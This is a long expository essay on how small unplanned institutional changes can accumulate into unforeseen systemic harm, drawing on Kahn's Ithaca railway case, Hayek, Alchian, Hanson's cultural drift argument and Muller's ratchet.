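# Cumulative unplanned institutional change and unforeseen systemic harm

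## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

Cumulative unplanned institutional change happens when a society's rules, organisations and shared practices change through many small steps whose overall result nobody has chosen. The worry is that these steps can combine and accumulate until they do great harm, if nothing removes the bad ones along the way. Economists, ecologists and political scientists have each encountered a version of this worry, and writers on artificial intelligence now raise it about handing work and decisions to machines.

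### The railway at Ithaca

The best-known example of the problem comes from *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, a 1966 essay by the Cornell University economist Alfred Kahn. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, the small city in New York State where Cornell is located. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, which retells the case, the train was the only reliable way to get there in all seasons, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. Fares no longer covered the cost of the service, and the railway withdrew it in May 1959. The Evening Times' *The Black Diamond Dies* (1959) describes the last run of the line's famous express that month. A handful of people turned up, mostly old-timers and mothers with children, and the conductor thought the number of customers was about normal.

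Neither the travellers nor the railway acted foolishly. A traveller planning one trip had no reason to think it would settle the railway's future, but the railway decided whether to keep the service by adding up those trips. Each trip by car therefore counted slightly against the train, even though the traveller assumed the train would still be running in the next snowstorm. Kahn's general point was that when a market combines the separate choices of a hundred consumers into one large outcome, it does not follow that those consumers would have voted for that outcome if asked.

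Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask each resident how much he or she would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. Suppose 10,000 residents each spend $4 a year on tickets but would each pledge $10, and the service costs $60,000 a year. The railway takes in $40,000 and closes, although the residents would have paid $100,000 to keep it. With N residents, average spending t, average pledge p and cost C, closing is a mistake when Nt < C < Np. As Kahn worded it, the test requires only that p exceed t, which is too weak. If total pledges exceeded ticket revenue but still fell short of the cost, residents would have been sorry to lose the train, but closing it would have been right.

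Nobody measured how much people would have pledged to keep the trains. Kahn judged by introspection that he would have pledged more than he had spent. The ecologist William Odum later wrote in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) that most inhabitants would have preferred to keep the trains, but he cites no survey. The harm in the founding example is therefore plausible but unmeasured. The same problem affects a larger-scale example in Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, an unsigned summary of Kahn's argument. In it, a visitor from space offers humanity a fast private vehicle in exchange for 40,000 deaths a year, endless commuting and decaying inner cities. People might have refused the offer, or they might have accepted it at once.

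The closure was also less accidental than the usual telling suggests. The railway petitioned to drop its express and received permission, so at least two bodies decided the matter. According to American Heritage, the heads of American railways had worked openly for at least a generation to shed most of their passenger business, though that is not evidence about Ithaca in particular. The case still supports a narrower lesson than "nobody decided", which is that the people whose choices supplied the reason for closing the service never had to decide whether to close it.

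### Institutions, selection and harm

An institution is a lasting rule, organisation or shared practice that shapes what many people do, such as a railway company or the habit of driving to work. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen observe in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that nearly all scholarly definitions include persistence, meaning that people cannot change an institution easily or at once. A bad institution therefore tends to stay once it is established.

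Change is unplanned when nobody chose its overall result, even if each step was deliberate. Mahoney and Thelen's example is the British House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it. Instead, a Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a later Labour government sharply reduced the number of hereditary peers. By their account, an assembly of aristocrats became a significant defender of civil liberties. Politicians intended each step, but it is hard to believe that anyone in 1911 was aiming for this result. The result is also not obviously bad, so small steps can produce a large unplanned change without causing harm.

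A selection mechanism is a process that makes harmful variants less likely to survive or be copied than better ones. Bankruptcy, elections and the imitation of successful neighbours can all work this way. A fire that destroys good and bad offices alike does not, because it leaves the good ones no more likely to survive. The mechanism also has to select for the right quality. The market in Ithaca sorted transport services by tickets sold, which is a poor measure of the value of having a train available in bad weather.

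Systemic harm is harm to the working of a whole system that can't be traced to one faulty part. Any use of the term needs a stated standard of harm, such as deaths, lost output or the wishes of the people affected, because an unforeseen outcome isn't necessarily harmful. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener illustrate this in *Ways To Go Wrong*, which lists common failures of social decision. They write that the medieval church would doubtless have resisted the Renaissance harder had it known that a secular Europe would follow. Few people now would call that outcome a catastrophe.

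### Three meanings of "drift"

"Drift", when used without an adjective, means change that selection does not guide. Practices spread or disappear by chance, or for reasons unrelated to whether they cause harm.

Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same while circumstances change, so that its effect changes. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, applies the idea to American social programmes since the 1970s. Most of them survived in form but covered a shrinking share of the risks that families faced. Hacker argues that much of this change was intended, despite the name "drift", though some was inadvertent. Opponents of the welfare state got what they wanted by blocking updates. When private health cover was shrinking in the early 1990s, for example, reformers tried to extend public protection, but a concerted counter-campaign defeated them. Because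 no programme changed, a history of enacted reforms would not record this episode.

In writing about accidents, "drift" also means daily practice moving away from written procedure, whereas policy drift happens when circumstances change and the rule does not. For example, a crew skips a check, nothing happens, and after a year skipping it is how the job is done. Normalization of deviance is the point at which an organisation treats such a departure from its own standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Mahoney and Thelen describe a similar process in politics, where gaps in the interpretation and enforcement of a rule let people apply it in new ways.

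### Adding up and giving way

Two changes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If h(A) is the harm that change A does alone, h(B) is the harm that change B does alone, and h(A,B) is the harm when both are present, then the interaction is h(A,B) − h(A) − h(B). If it is zero, the harms add. If it is positive, the joint harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms, and if it is negative, the harms partly cancel.

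In Odum's environmental cases, small harms sometimes simply add up and probably sometimes interact. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared through hundreds of small conversions that nobody had planned as a whole. The total loss was the sum of the acres converted, so anyone keeping a tally could have foreseen it. In the Florida Everglades, people added one canal, road, well or retirement village at a time, and the results included a reduced flow of surface water, harsher droughts and unnaturally hot fires. Odum does not measure whether the joint damage exceeded the sum of the separate effects, but it plausibly did where land lost its water and then burned. The interaction is clearer in Ithaca. In Living Economics' summary, the loss of passengers to cars made it harder for railways to attract capital and good managers, and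 service got worse, which gave the remaining passengers more reason to drive.

Whether harms add or interact matters mostly for foresight. If they add, people can examine each change separately and sum the results. If they interact, people have to examine combinations, and a hundred changes form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups. Careful people can therefore check every change and still miss an interaction.

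Sudden failure differs from slow decline in having a threshold, a level of accumulated change beyond which a small further step has a large effect. The air of Los Angeles in the 1940s and 1950s, another of Odum's cases, got gradually worse with each new factory and family car. The railway, by contrast, lost one fare with each passenger but kept running for a long time, until revenue no longer covered cost and the whole service ended. A threshold is therefore a source of interaction even when the changes themselves simply add up, because the last step does great damage only if the earlier ones have been taken. Kahn and Wiener describe a similar effect, in which a bizarre combination of accidents "swamps" a system that could have handled each one alone.

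People can detect a slow decline by measuring it, but the record before a sudden failure may look like one of safety. Mahoney and Thelen take an example from Dan Slater's work on Indonesia, where Suharto's regime seemed extremely durable. Suharto concentrated power by balancing factions, but this also weakened the organisations he had co-opted and so prepared the way for the regime's later collapse.

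### The four conditions

Kahn's argument establishes that reasonable choices can produce an unwanted result. The larger claim is that unplanned changes can accumulate into a systemic harm that nobody foresaw, and for that four things have to be true together:

1. Harmful changes keep arising.
2. Each one is too small for people to notice or resist.
3. The changes interact, so that together they do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.
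4. Nothing removes them fast enough.

The condition concerns how often harmful changes arise, since few people would dispute that they do. A count showing that they are rare among new rules and practices, or that they become less frequent as a field matures, would be evidence against it. The count has to include changes that did good or had no effect, so a catalogue of damage like Odum's, however accurate, cannot supply the rate.

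The second condition fails where people saw the harm coming, objected and lost. A conflict of interests then explains the harm, and the small size of the steps has little to do with it. Hacker's account of the health care fight is an example, as are the railway presidents who wanted to be rid of their passengers. In other cases, which fall in between, people noticed the problem but did not resist it. Kahn and Wiener report having seen new issues that every official agreed were significant but that stayed neglected because they were nobody's job.

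A finding that the damage equals the sum of what the changes do separately, or that one of them would have caused all of it alone, would count against the third condition. Showing that the harm would not have happened without a particular change is not enough, because every change in an interacting set may be necessary. Accumulation could still be harmful if this condition failed, as the marshes show, but the claim would then be only that no one had added up the separate effects, though anyone could have.

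"Fast enough", in the fourth condition, compares how quickly harmful changes arrive with how quickly they are removed. If a harmful changes arrive each year and each lasts L years on average, the number in force settles at about a × L. Ten a year, lasting twenty years each, makes 200; if they lasted ten years each, the number would be 100. Either figure is dangerous only if it exceeds the threshold, so slow removal does not prove the claim by itself. Evidence that harmful practices disappear sooner than harmless ones, and soon enough to keep their number well below the dangerous level, would count against the claim. In politics, there is some reason to expect otherwise. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, a commentary on Hacker's work, notes that abolishing a programme in the United States is extremely difficult because so many actors can veto it. He was thinking of popular programmes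 such as Social Security, but the same obstacles protect bad ones.

All of these tests depend on recognising gradual change, and the scholarship on how to do this is weak. Rocco and Thurston (2013) complain in *From metaphors to measures* that work on identifying policy drift and related kinds of change has not produced clear empirical indicators. Without indicators fixed in advance, an observer who already knows that an institution failed can nearly always find a series of small steps preceding the failure. One well-documented case is enough to show that gradual change can cause unforeseen systemic harm, but showing that it usually does requires counting all the institutions that changed just as gradually, including those that came out unharmed or improved.

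### The rival claims

One rival view, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the fourth condition is false because experience filters unplanned change. On this view, groups with bad practices fail or copy groups with better ones. Another economist, Robin Hanson, doubts that this is still true. A separate rival view is that planned steps with checks are safer than unplanned ones. In staged deployment, for example, a technology is released in steps, with a check after each and the option to stop or reverse. This second view could be true even if all four conditions hold, and it would matter most in that case.

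The older sources give planning only qualified support. Kahn and Wiener favour limited objectives, which they think seldom block further progress, and want planners to put off irrevocable choices while the facts are uncertain. Odum wanted stronger decision-makers at the upper levels of government but conceded that such agencies get tangled in red tape and leave the decisions to lower levels by default.

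Philosophical arguments and formal models can show that a harmful accumulation of changes is possible, and under what assumptions. Experiments can show whether people in a controlled setting let bad variants build up. Counts of repeals and closures can measure how fast rules and organizations are removed, and accident investigations can trace how small changes combined in cases that ended badly. Arguments about AI can show only how the same mechanism might operate where the outcome is still unknown.

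## Whether history filters out bad institutions

Small unplanned changes do not add up to great harm if something removes the harmful ones quickly enough. An old tradition in political thought holds that experience removes them, and that people should therefore hesitate before replacing an institution whose purpose they cannot see. Defenders of this view have to explain what varies, what people copy and what disappears. Edmund Burke, Friedrich Hayek and Armen Alchian gave different answers, and some serious objections to one of them barely apply to another.

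### Three accounts of the filter

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the statesman Edmund Burke argued that each person's private stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on what nations had learned over ages. In his account, laws, offices and customs vary because each generation amends them to meet new difficulties. People copy them out of habit and what he called prejudice, a settled attachment to a way of acting, and they remove faulty parts through repair. His model was the English settlement of 1688, when, as he saw it, Parliament changed the succession to the throne and left the rest of the constitution intact. Such repair depends on someone noticing the fault, and people are least likely to notice it when harm builds up slowly.

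The economist Hayek relied less on repair and more on competition between groups. He thought that humans inherited rules suited to bands of fifteen to forty people who defended a territory against outsiders, and that larger societies had to suppress some of those rules. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he writes that some individuals broke traditional rules and adopted new ones, "not because they understood them to be better", but because groups that acted on them prospered more than others. In this account, groups differ in their rules of conduct, which people learn from others. Hayek stressed that a person can learn from any number of "ancestors", not only from parents, as Whitman (1998) points out in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*. A rule disappears when another group displaces the people who follow it, or when that group's practices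 replace theirs. Hayek admitted that this had often been bloody, though he thought it need not be.

The economist Alchian (1950) gave the most exact of the three accounts. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, he asked how anyone could predict the behaviour of firms if no firm can know which action will bring the most profit. He began with an extreme case in which nobody thinks. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road has them can predict where the traffic will be, even though none of the travellers planned anything. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic pattern changes too, although nobody has changed route.

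Real firms use different methods because some people innovate on purpose and others hit on something new by imitating badly. Managers copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup or an accounting ratio. Firms that lose money disappear. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have relatively lower costs and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labour anyway.

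Alchian recognized that this guarantees little. To survive, a firm must make a positive profit, which requires it only to do better than its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly and a better method exists that nobody has tried. Improvement by small steps can stop short of the best method. Alchian compared it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down before it could reach the top of the mound. Profit also measures only what customers pay. It leaves out harm to people who are not party to the sale and, as the Ithaca railway showed, it can miss the value of a service to people who seldom use it.

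Alchian also gave a reason to distrust long survival as a sign of merit. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. By Alchian's figures, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. The usual approximation for a fair game, in which the chance of lasting n tosses is about √(2/πn), gives slightly lower numbers, about 80 and 8.

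The same formula bears on Burke's respect for age. A pair that has lasted ten years has a 71 per cent chance of lasting ten more, and a pair that has lasted a century has the same chance of lasting another. An old game is therefore likely to outlast a young one, even though no player has any skill. Before inferring merit from an institution's age, we would need to know how many comparable institutions started and how many would have survived by chance alone.

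### What keeps a useful rule in place

The philosopher Jon Elster objected to explaining an institution by its benefits without also showing how those benefits keep it going. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he listed what such a functional explanation must establish. The institution must have an effect that benefits some group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and the group must not recognise that the institution causes it. Finally, the effect must maintain the institution through a causal loop that runs through the group, and this loop is much harder to find than a benefit of an old custom.

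Alchian can meet this demand. A cheaper method raises profit, and profit lets the firm survive and grow, whether or not anyone in it understands why. In Burke's account, by contrast, people see a fault and mend it on purpose, so the explanation is ordinary human intention and depends on how good their judgement is. Hayek outlines a loop in which a rule makes a group prosper, prosperity makes the group grow, and more people then follow the rule. He leaves open what counts as prospering and how the group's gain reaches the person who has to obey.

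The economist Viktor Vanberg argues in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought* (1994) that Hayek's phrase "the survival of the successful" is a tautology unless someone specifies the constraints under which the competition takes place. If we know the rules of a tennis tournament, we can predict which skills the surviving players will probably have, but otherwise we can say only that they survived. Hayek never explicitly discusses the constraints his argument presupposes, so Vanberg tries to reconstruct them from what Hayek wrote about market competition.

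Market competition alone cannot settle whether history filters out bad institutions. Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, observes that no market exists "as such", because every market operates within some set of formal or informal rules. Alchian's account of how competition selects firms takes those rules for granted. Hayek needs a different process to explain the rules themselves, and Vanberg argues that he moves between two without saying so. In one, a rule spreads because it benefits each person who follows it, while in the other it spreads because it helps the group, even at the follower's expense.

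Suppose a town has 100 traders, and each honest sale costs the seller 10 but creates trust worth 1 to every trader, including the seller. The town gains 100 from each honest sale, but the seller bears the whole cost and gets back only 1, so a cheat does better by 9 on every sale. Honest towns will outgrow dishonest ones, but within each town honesty will tend to disappear. The outcome depends on how fast each process works, and we cannot infer it from Hayek's general statement that successful groups prevail.

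One reply is that the group can give its members a selfish reason to follow the rule. In the example, if a cheat loses more than 9 because other traders refuse to deal with him, a selfish person does better by being honest. Vanberg (2019), in *Cultural evolution, group selection and downward causation*, proposes a similar reading of Hayek, in which group selection explains a rule only if some mechanism turns the group's advantage into incentives for individuals. This meets Elster's demand but narrows the claim, since each rule now needs its own mechanism, and a rule's age doesn't show that it has one.

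Another reply is that groups need not die for their rules to disappear. *The Evolution of the Market*, an essay on Hayek, suggests that the task is to explain how rules survive and replicate, not how people do. A declining town, for example, can copy its neighbour's weights and measures without losing any inhabitants. Steele (1987), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, is harsher, calling the theory "scarcely tenable" by the standards of Darwinian selection. He offers another route by which institutions might develop, and says that David Hume, Adam Ferguson and Carl Menger, whom Hayek took for predecessors, had this route in mind.

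Whitman shows that Hayek repeatedly rejected the view, which critics have often attributed to him, that whatever survives must be good. Hayek wrote that cockroaches had also survived for a long time and that their survival gave them no moral value, that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs, and that judge-made law may need legislation to correct it. Whitman adds that selection would reliably produce the best result only with unlimited time and a fixed environment. In practice it is always incomplete, just as the human spine still has the remnants of a tail. New rules can also change the conditions under which older ones worked, so that rule B displaces rule A, C displaces B, and then A displaces C.

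This defence weakens Hayek's position, because if bad rules may be awaiting removal at any given date, we can infer little from the existence of a filter about how much harm has built up in the meantime. The defensible part of the Hayekian case is the presumption that a rule deserves more trust if many independent groups have tried it under conditions like the present ones, and those that abandoned it came to regret doing so, than if it has merely lasted.

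### Adaptation by judgement

In *Cultural Selection*, the philosopher Lewens raises a different objection, that practices can improve without any contest between groups or their members. Lewens imagines two ways of building a kayak, with builders who attract equal numbers of learners. One method is more sensible, so its steps are easier to remember and more learners end up using it. A still better method then replaces that one, and the process continues. Kayaks improve over generations, but no selection has occurred on the strict definition used by the cultural-evolution theorists Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, because no builder attracted more learners than another.

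Lewens finds a precedent in Charles Darwin. Darwin explained the moral sense by natural selection, first among individuals and then among tribes, but he did not use selection to explain how moral rules went on improving. He attributed that improvement to language, to experience of what makes people's lives go better, and to the reasoning that leads someone to extend sympathy from a tribe to a nation and then to all nations.

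Lewens shows that the filter can be human judgement, as when learners choose the kayak that floats. Their choice still counts as a selection mechanism in the broader sense introduced earlier, so his argument does not rule out a filter. Human judgement works as a filter only where people can tell better from worse. People can see within an hour that a kayak leaks, but a custom about when to marry or how to raise children may take two generations to show its effects, and by then many other things will have changed.

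Defenders of selection can reply that good judgement is itself a product of selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell, whom Lewens discusses, argued that the rules of thumb that steer inventors away from hopeless designs came from earlier blind trial and error. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points to communities that remove poisons from their food by methods they barely understand, and that are right to keep using them. This example supports Burke's argument well, since someone who dropped a step because it looked pointless might be poisoned.

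Lewens discusses one of these cases, the Tukanoan people of Amazonia, who process poisonous manioc tubers and wait two days before cooking the bread. He argues that blind copying cannot explain how this method arose, and that deliberate learning and a general taste for fermented food must have contributed. Both sides can be right, because people may need judgement to invent a practice that later generations may do well to keep without knowing the reason. The Tukanoan case does not justify trusting every custom whose purpose is unknown, because poisoning is a quick and reliable sign of a bad method, and most institutions are never tested this way.

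### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson accepts that cultural evolution made humanity successful but thinks it has stopped working for an important class of behaviour. In his Overcoming Bias post *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car on a winding road. Whether the car stays on the road depends on its speed, the bends, and how quickly and accurately the driver corrects the steering. If enough of these get worse together, a crash is likely.

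In a culture, variety supplies alternatives, and selection pressure removes the ones that work badly. Changes in the environment make old solutions obsolete, and internal drift introduces changes regardless of whether they help. Variety and selection therefore have to be strong enough to correct for the rates of environmental change and drift. Hanson gives no formula for how strong that is, and he argues from the direction in which each of these four factors has moved.

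Three hundred years ago, he says, the balance was good. There were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, the population doubled only about once in a thousand years, and war, famine and pandemics put every culture under pressure. If one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then all four conditions have worsened:

- **Variety:** the peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites.
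- **Selection pressure:** health, wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die, and the main pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have their effect.
- **Environmental change:** the world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years.
- **Internal drift:** people now treat as heroes the activists who campaign for large cultural changes, and Hanson thinks those changes mostly have nothing to do with adaptation.

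Hanson does not think this applies to technology or business practice, where he sees record rates of innovation. A firm can try a new method without anyone else's agreement, and if the method fails, the firm can go bankrupt alone. Alchian's filter still has thousands of variants to select from. The environment changes quickly for firms too, but they vary and fail quickly enough to keep up. Shared norms are different because people who break them suffer for being out of step, even if their way is better. Someone who wants to marry ten years earlier than everyone else needs a partner, and usually a family and an employer, who will go along with it. Hanson compares such norms to the features that define a biological species, which evolve faster across many small species than in one large one.

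In Overcoming Bias' *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson also suggests that values may have become harder to copy accurately because modern people inherit fewer specific rituals and more abstract goals, which they have to infer from what others do. Each person infers something slightly different. Averaging 100 independent examples shrinks a learner's random error to about a tenth of its size, but if everyone learns from the same film or song, they share the same error, which averaging does not remove. Hanson concedes that abstract goals have an advantage in a fast-changing world, where specific customs go out of date, and that drift might have been worse without them.

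Hanson gives too little support for the historical part of his argument. War, famine and disease selected for better norms only if cultures with those norms survived more often. He also doesn't count how often cultures died out, and he would need measured rates of group extinction to show that selection was once as fast as he supposes.

### Fertility and the remedies

Hanson's main example is the falling birth rate. He reads it as a sign that the dominant culture has become maladaptive, meaning its norms tend to reduce the survival or spread of the group that holds them. He expects that if current trends continue, world population and the economy will peak and decline, and innovation will stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling about every twenty years, would then dominate the world within a few centuries, as he says the early Christians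 did in Rome.

That forecast's arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the growth rate. A group of one million needs 13 doublings to reach eight billion, which takes 260 years if it doubles every 20 years and 520 years if it doubles every 40. The group must also retain its children as members and keep its customs throughout. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical forum post, thinks a growing Amish population would more likely change, with liberal groups splitting off and becoming the majority again.

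The claim that a smaller population would end innovation is also open to doubt. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a mostly sympathetic writer who interviewed Hanson, calls it the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on economic models such as one by Charles Jones, who says his results are "not a forecast". Boyd thinks science and engineering now depend more on specialised institutions than on the number of people, and that extra population brings diminishing returns. Hanson answers that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing if it came early enough, but he doubted it would come within the 50 to 100 years he thinks remain. Nothing Human found this view pessimistic. Even if AI did come in time, the underlying problem with norms would remain.

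The other symptoms he lists, including mental illness, drug addiction, complicated law and overspending on medicine and education, are weaker evidence. He calls them believable cases but does not show that drift caused any of them. Each has rival explanations, and several can be called excessive only against a stated standard.

Hanson acknowledges that the remedies are bad. Splitting the world into many insular groups with deep cultural differences would restore variety, but it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, at what he calls "obviously severe costs". Higher fertility might bring back competition, and with it poverty. AI systems or emulated human minds would face strong economic pressure, but they would add to cultural selection only if they were free to develop their own cultures. He warns that any of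 these might not help enough, and that replacing natural selection of cultures with some other process would be even more radical.

Milder measures also have problems. Nothing Human considers paying for more unusual communities, but objects that unless these are very insular, their children will join the majority culture. Paying for insular ones would mean subsidising cults, which voters would not accept. National governments could try to steer their own cultures, but most such attempts have failed, often with terrible results. Hanson would also let profit-seeking organisations take over more of what custom now governs, such as child-rearing and education, an idea many people find repugnant.

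A problem can be real and have no good solution, so the harms of war and poverty do not refute the diagnosis. But anyone who wants to act on it needs strong evidence, because those harms are certain and immediate, while the decline that war and poverty would be meant to prevent is a projection over centuries.

### Maladaptive and bad

A norm can be maladaptive and still be good for the people who live by it. Hanson himself suggests that modern people are returning to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war and dominance. Few would want to reverse all this to have more descendants. Conversely, a rule of conquest or forced marriage might help a group spread and still be terrible.

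Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their lineage to achieve something in the long run needs it to survive. This is a good argument about means, but it applies only to goals that require a continuing lineage, and values can also pass to people who are not descendants. Lewens describes a distinction, due to Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, between how many children a culture's followers have and how many people copy the culture. A religion of celibacy may leave its followers with no children and still spread rapidly if it appeals to enough converts. Modern low-fertility culture has so far spread very successfully through copying.

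Readers of Hanson's blog have asked whether drift might be good. One points out that people in 1500 would have thought women voting and owning land "horrifically maladaptive", though we now regard these as progress. The example shows that an earlier age's disapproval is poor evidence of harm. It does not show that the changes were maladaptive, because a practice can horrify people without causing them to die out.

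Hayek's admirers face the same difficulty. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* argues that market morality has maladaptive tendencies of its own and is too weak to create groups that survive in competition. If that is right, someone who values markets because evolution favoured them has to give up either that reason or the belief that markets are valuable. Vanberg proposes a better standard, judging institutions by how much they benefit the people living with them, and thinks it fits most of Hayek's work. By that standard, an institution's survival is at best evidence of its merit.

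### Replacement by the Amish

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why Hanson considers replacement by the Amish a problem. If a better adapted culture replaces a poorly adapted one, selection is working "as intended". Hanson fears losing things that his own culture values, such as liberality and innovation, so the evolutionary argument seems to add nothing to a wish for that culture to continue. A reply, evidently by Hanson, largely accepts this. It argues that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement by a Christian one, and that the outside view is meant to make them see the threat. Another comment notes that the fall of such a global culture would do widespread damage.

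The critic is right that this would be selection, but it would offer little protection against accumulated harm. It would take centuries to act, leaving harmful norms in place in the meantime, and it would remove them by removing the whole society that holds them, along with its harmless norms. It also would not select norms one at a time. If the Amish prevailed because they had many children, their limits on schooling and technology would spread too, whether or not those limits had helped. Hanson expects the winners to grow rich and peaceful in turn, form a new world culture and start drifting again.

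Nothing Human also points out that people want to preserve parts of their culture even when selection works against them, yet Hanson partly blames that wish for the trouble. The way out is to separate preserving a practice from restarting competition among whole civilisations. Someone who wants to save a practice of open inquiry might found institutions for that purpose, as monasteries once preserved learning.

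### Random or directed change

Hanson says drift can be an unpredictable random walk or a predictable return to human nature, for example to laziness and selfishness. After 100 random steps of equal size, a culture will typically be about 10 steps from where it started, because many steps cancel out, whereas 100 steps in one direction will take it 100 steps away. A directed trend therefore does damage faster, but people can also foresee it, which weakens the claim that the harm was unforeseen.

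The fall in birth rates looks directed rather than random. Comparing cultures would normally help test this, since independent random walks should scatter, while a common cause should push every culture the same way. But if there is only one world culture, as Hanson assumes, everyone would move together in either case, so this comparison can't test his explanation. The best remaining evidence would be a trend that he had predicted from human nature before anyone observed it. A list of forager-like habits drawn up afterwards is weaker evidence.

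The word "drift" also fits activism less well than Hanson supposes. Some campaigns spread because of fashion and status, as he says, but others, such as the campaign against slavery, succeeded because people identified a harmful institution and got rid of it. That may have had nothing to do with adaptation if adaptation is measured by number of descendants, but it is what a mechanism that selects against harm is supposed to do. Hanson asserts only that successful campaigns were mostly unrelated to adaptive pressures, and he would need to show that most of them made things worse or had no effect.

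### Reason in place of selection

If deliberate reform can remove harmful norms, the loss of competition between cultures matters less. Vanberg uses Hayek's own work to defend this possibility. Hayek compared the liberal to a gardener who creates good conditions for growth, and he wanted governments to improve the legal framework of markets. Vanberg says that the unplanned origin of good institutions is no reason to proceed without foresight now. Some lines in Hayek's last book suggest otherwise, including the remark that our wishes are "largely irrelevant" to which rules prevail, but Vanberg thinks the book's case for the market can be defended on rational grounds.

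Hanson is much less hopeful about reasoned choice. A commenter on Overcoming Bias replies that the limits of reason he describes may depend on circumstances. The commenter thinks some people can judge the long-term effects of social change fairly well and with suitable modesty, but the public does not hear them. If so, better public argument would be a remedy, though the commenter grants that a culture that has damaged its own ways of reasoning will find it hard to repair them.

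Alchian's conditions for learning by trial and error suggest a more basic limit. To judge whether a trial succeeded, people need to compare its result with what other actions would have brought, and they cannot do this reliably in a changing environment. When every country adopts the same norm at about the same time, nobody can see what would have happened without it. The loss of variety therefore weakens people's ability to evaluate institutions by reasoning, as well as weakening selection. Reformers can partly restore the comparison by changing one rule in one place and keeping the old rule elsewhere, which is close to what Karl Popper meant by piecemeal reform. This is practical for a school timetable or a tax, but much harder for norms about marriage and children, because the results take decades to appear and families cannot easily try a different norm alone.

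## Models of accumulation under weak selection

The number of harmful practices in a society depends on how fast they are removed, whether by competition, imitation or deliberate reform. Suppose a society acquires 10 harmful practices a year and removes 20 per cent of its stock each year. The stock settles at 50, where the 10 practices removed each year match the 10 acquired. If the society removes only 2 per cent a year, the stock settles at 500. Both results follow from the earlier formula a × L, with an average life L of 5 years in the first case and 50 in the second.

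The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of practices. A stock of n practices forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 pairs for 50 practices and 124,750 for 500. So a tenfold fall in the removal rate raises the number of pairs about a hundredfold. If one pair in a thousand is dangerous, the society that removes practices quickly has about one dangerous pair, and the society that removes them slowly has about 125.

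People could easily miss the build-up. If the removal rate fell from 20 to 2 per cent overnight, the stock would grow from 50 to 59 in the first year. It would reach about 132 after ten years and take about 34 years to get halfway from 50 to 500.

These figures are invented, and real ones can come only from counts of repeals and closures. The model also keeps the removal rate constant, but in practice it could rise or fall. People may put more effort into reform once conditions get bad enough, which would keep the stock well below 500. But a large stock of rules may also make each one harder to repeal, because other rules come to depend on it. The pair count includes all possible interactions, but most practices don't affect each other, and some partly offset each other's harm, as when a tedious inspection catches the errors that a badly designed form produces.

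### Muller's ratchet

A model from genetics shows when selection can and can't keep harm in check. According to *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift*, Hermann Muller pointed out in 1964 that a population without sexual reproduction may permanently lose its healthiest type, and Joseph Felsenstein named this process Muller's ratchet ten years later.

*Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (Neher and Shraiman, 2012) analyses the classic model of Muller's ratchet. A population of N individuals reproduces by copying. Each copy picks up U new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation lowers its carrier's growth rate by a fraction s. Mutations never reverse, so offspring always have at least as many as their parent. Mutation keeps adding damage, while selection lets less damaged individuals leave more offspring. In a very large population,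 the two processes balance when the average individual carries U/s mutations. The number of mutations per individual then follows a Poisson distribution, so about N·exp(−U/s) individuals are in the least-damaged group.

With N = 10,000 and U = 0.1, the result depends heavily on s. If each mutation reduces fitness by 5 per cent (s = 0.05), the average individual carries two, and about 1,350 individuals carry none. If each reduces it by 1 per cent (s = 0.01), the average individual carries ten, and the formula gives 0.45 undamaged individuals. The undamaged class therefore almost disappears when mutations are less harmful. Once its last member dies without undamaged offspring, nothing can recreate it. The ratchet has then "clicked", and the class with one mutation is the fittest that remains. That class can be lost in the same way.

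The ratchet's click rate depends on the size of the best class multiplied by s. Neher and Shraiman cite earlier work showing that the rate is exponentially small when this product is large. The product is about 68 in the example with s = 0.05, so clicks are extremely rare, and about 0.005 with s = 0.01, so they are frequent. Neher and Shraiman add that selection responds late. When the best class shrinks by chance, the population's average fitness falls only later, as the loss passes down through its descendants. Until then, the best class has no extra advantage to help it recover, and this delay speeds up the ratchet. A firm that loses its best engineers may be in a similar position, since it can sell their designs for years before its results get worse.

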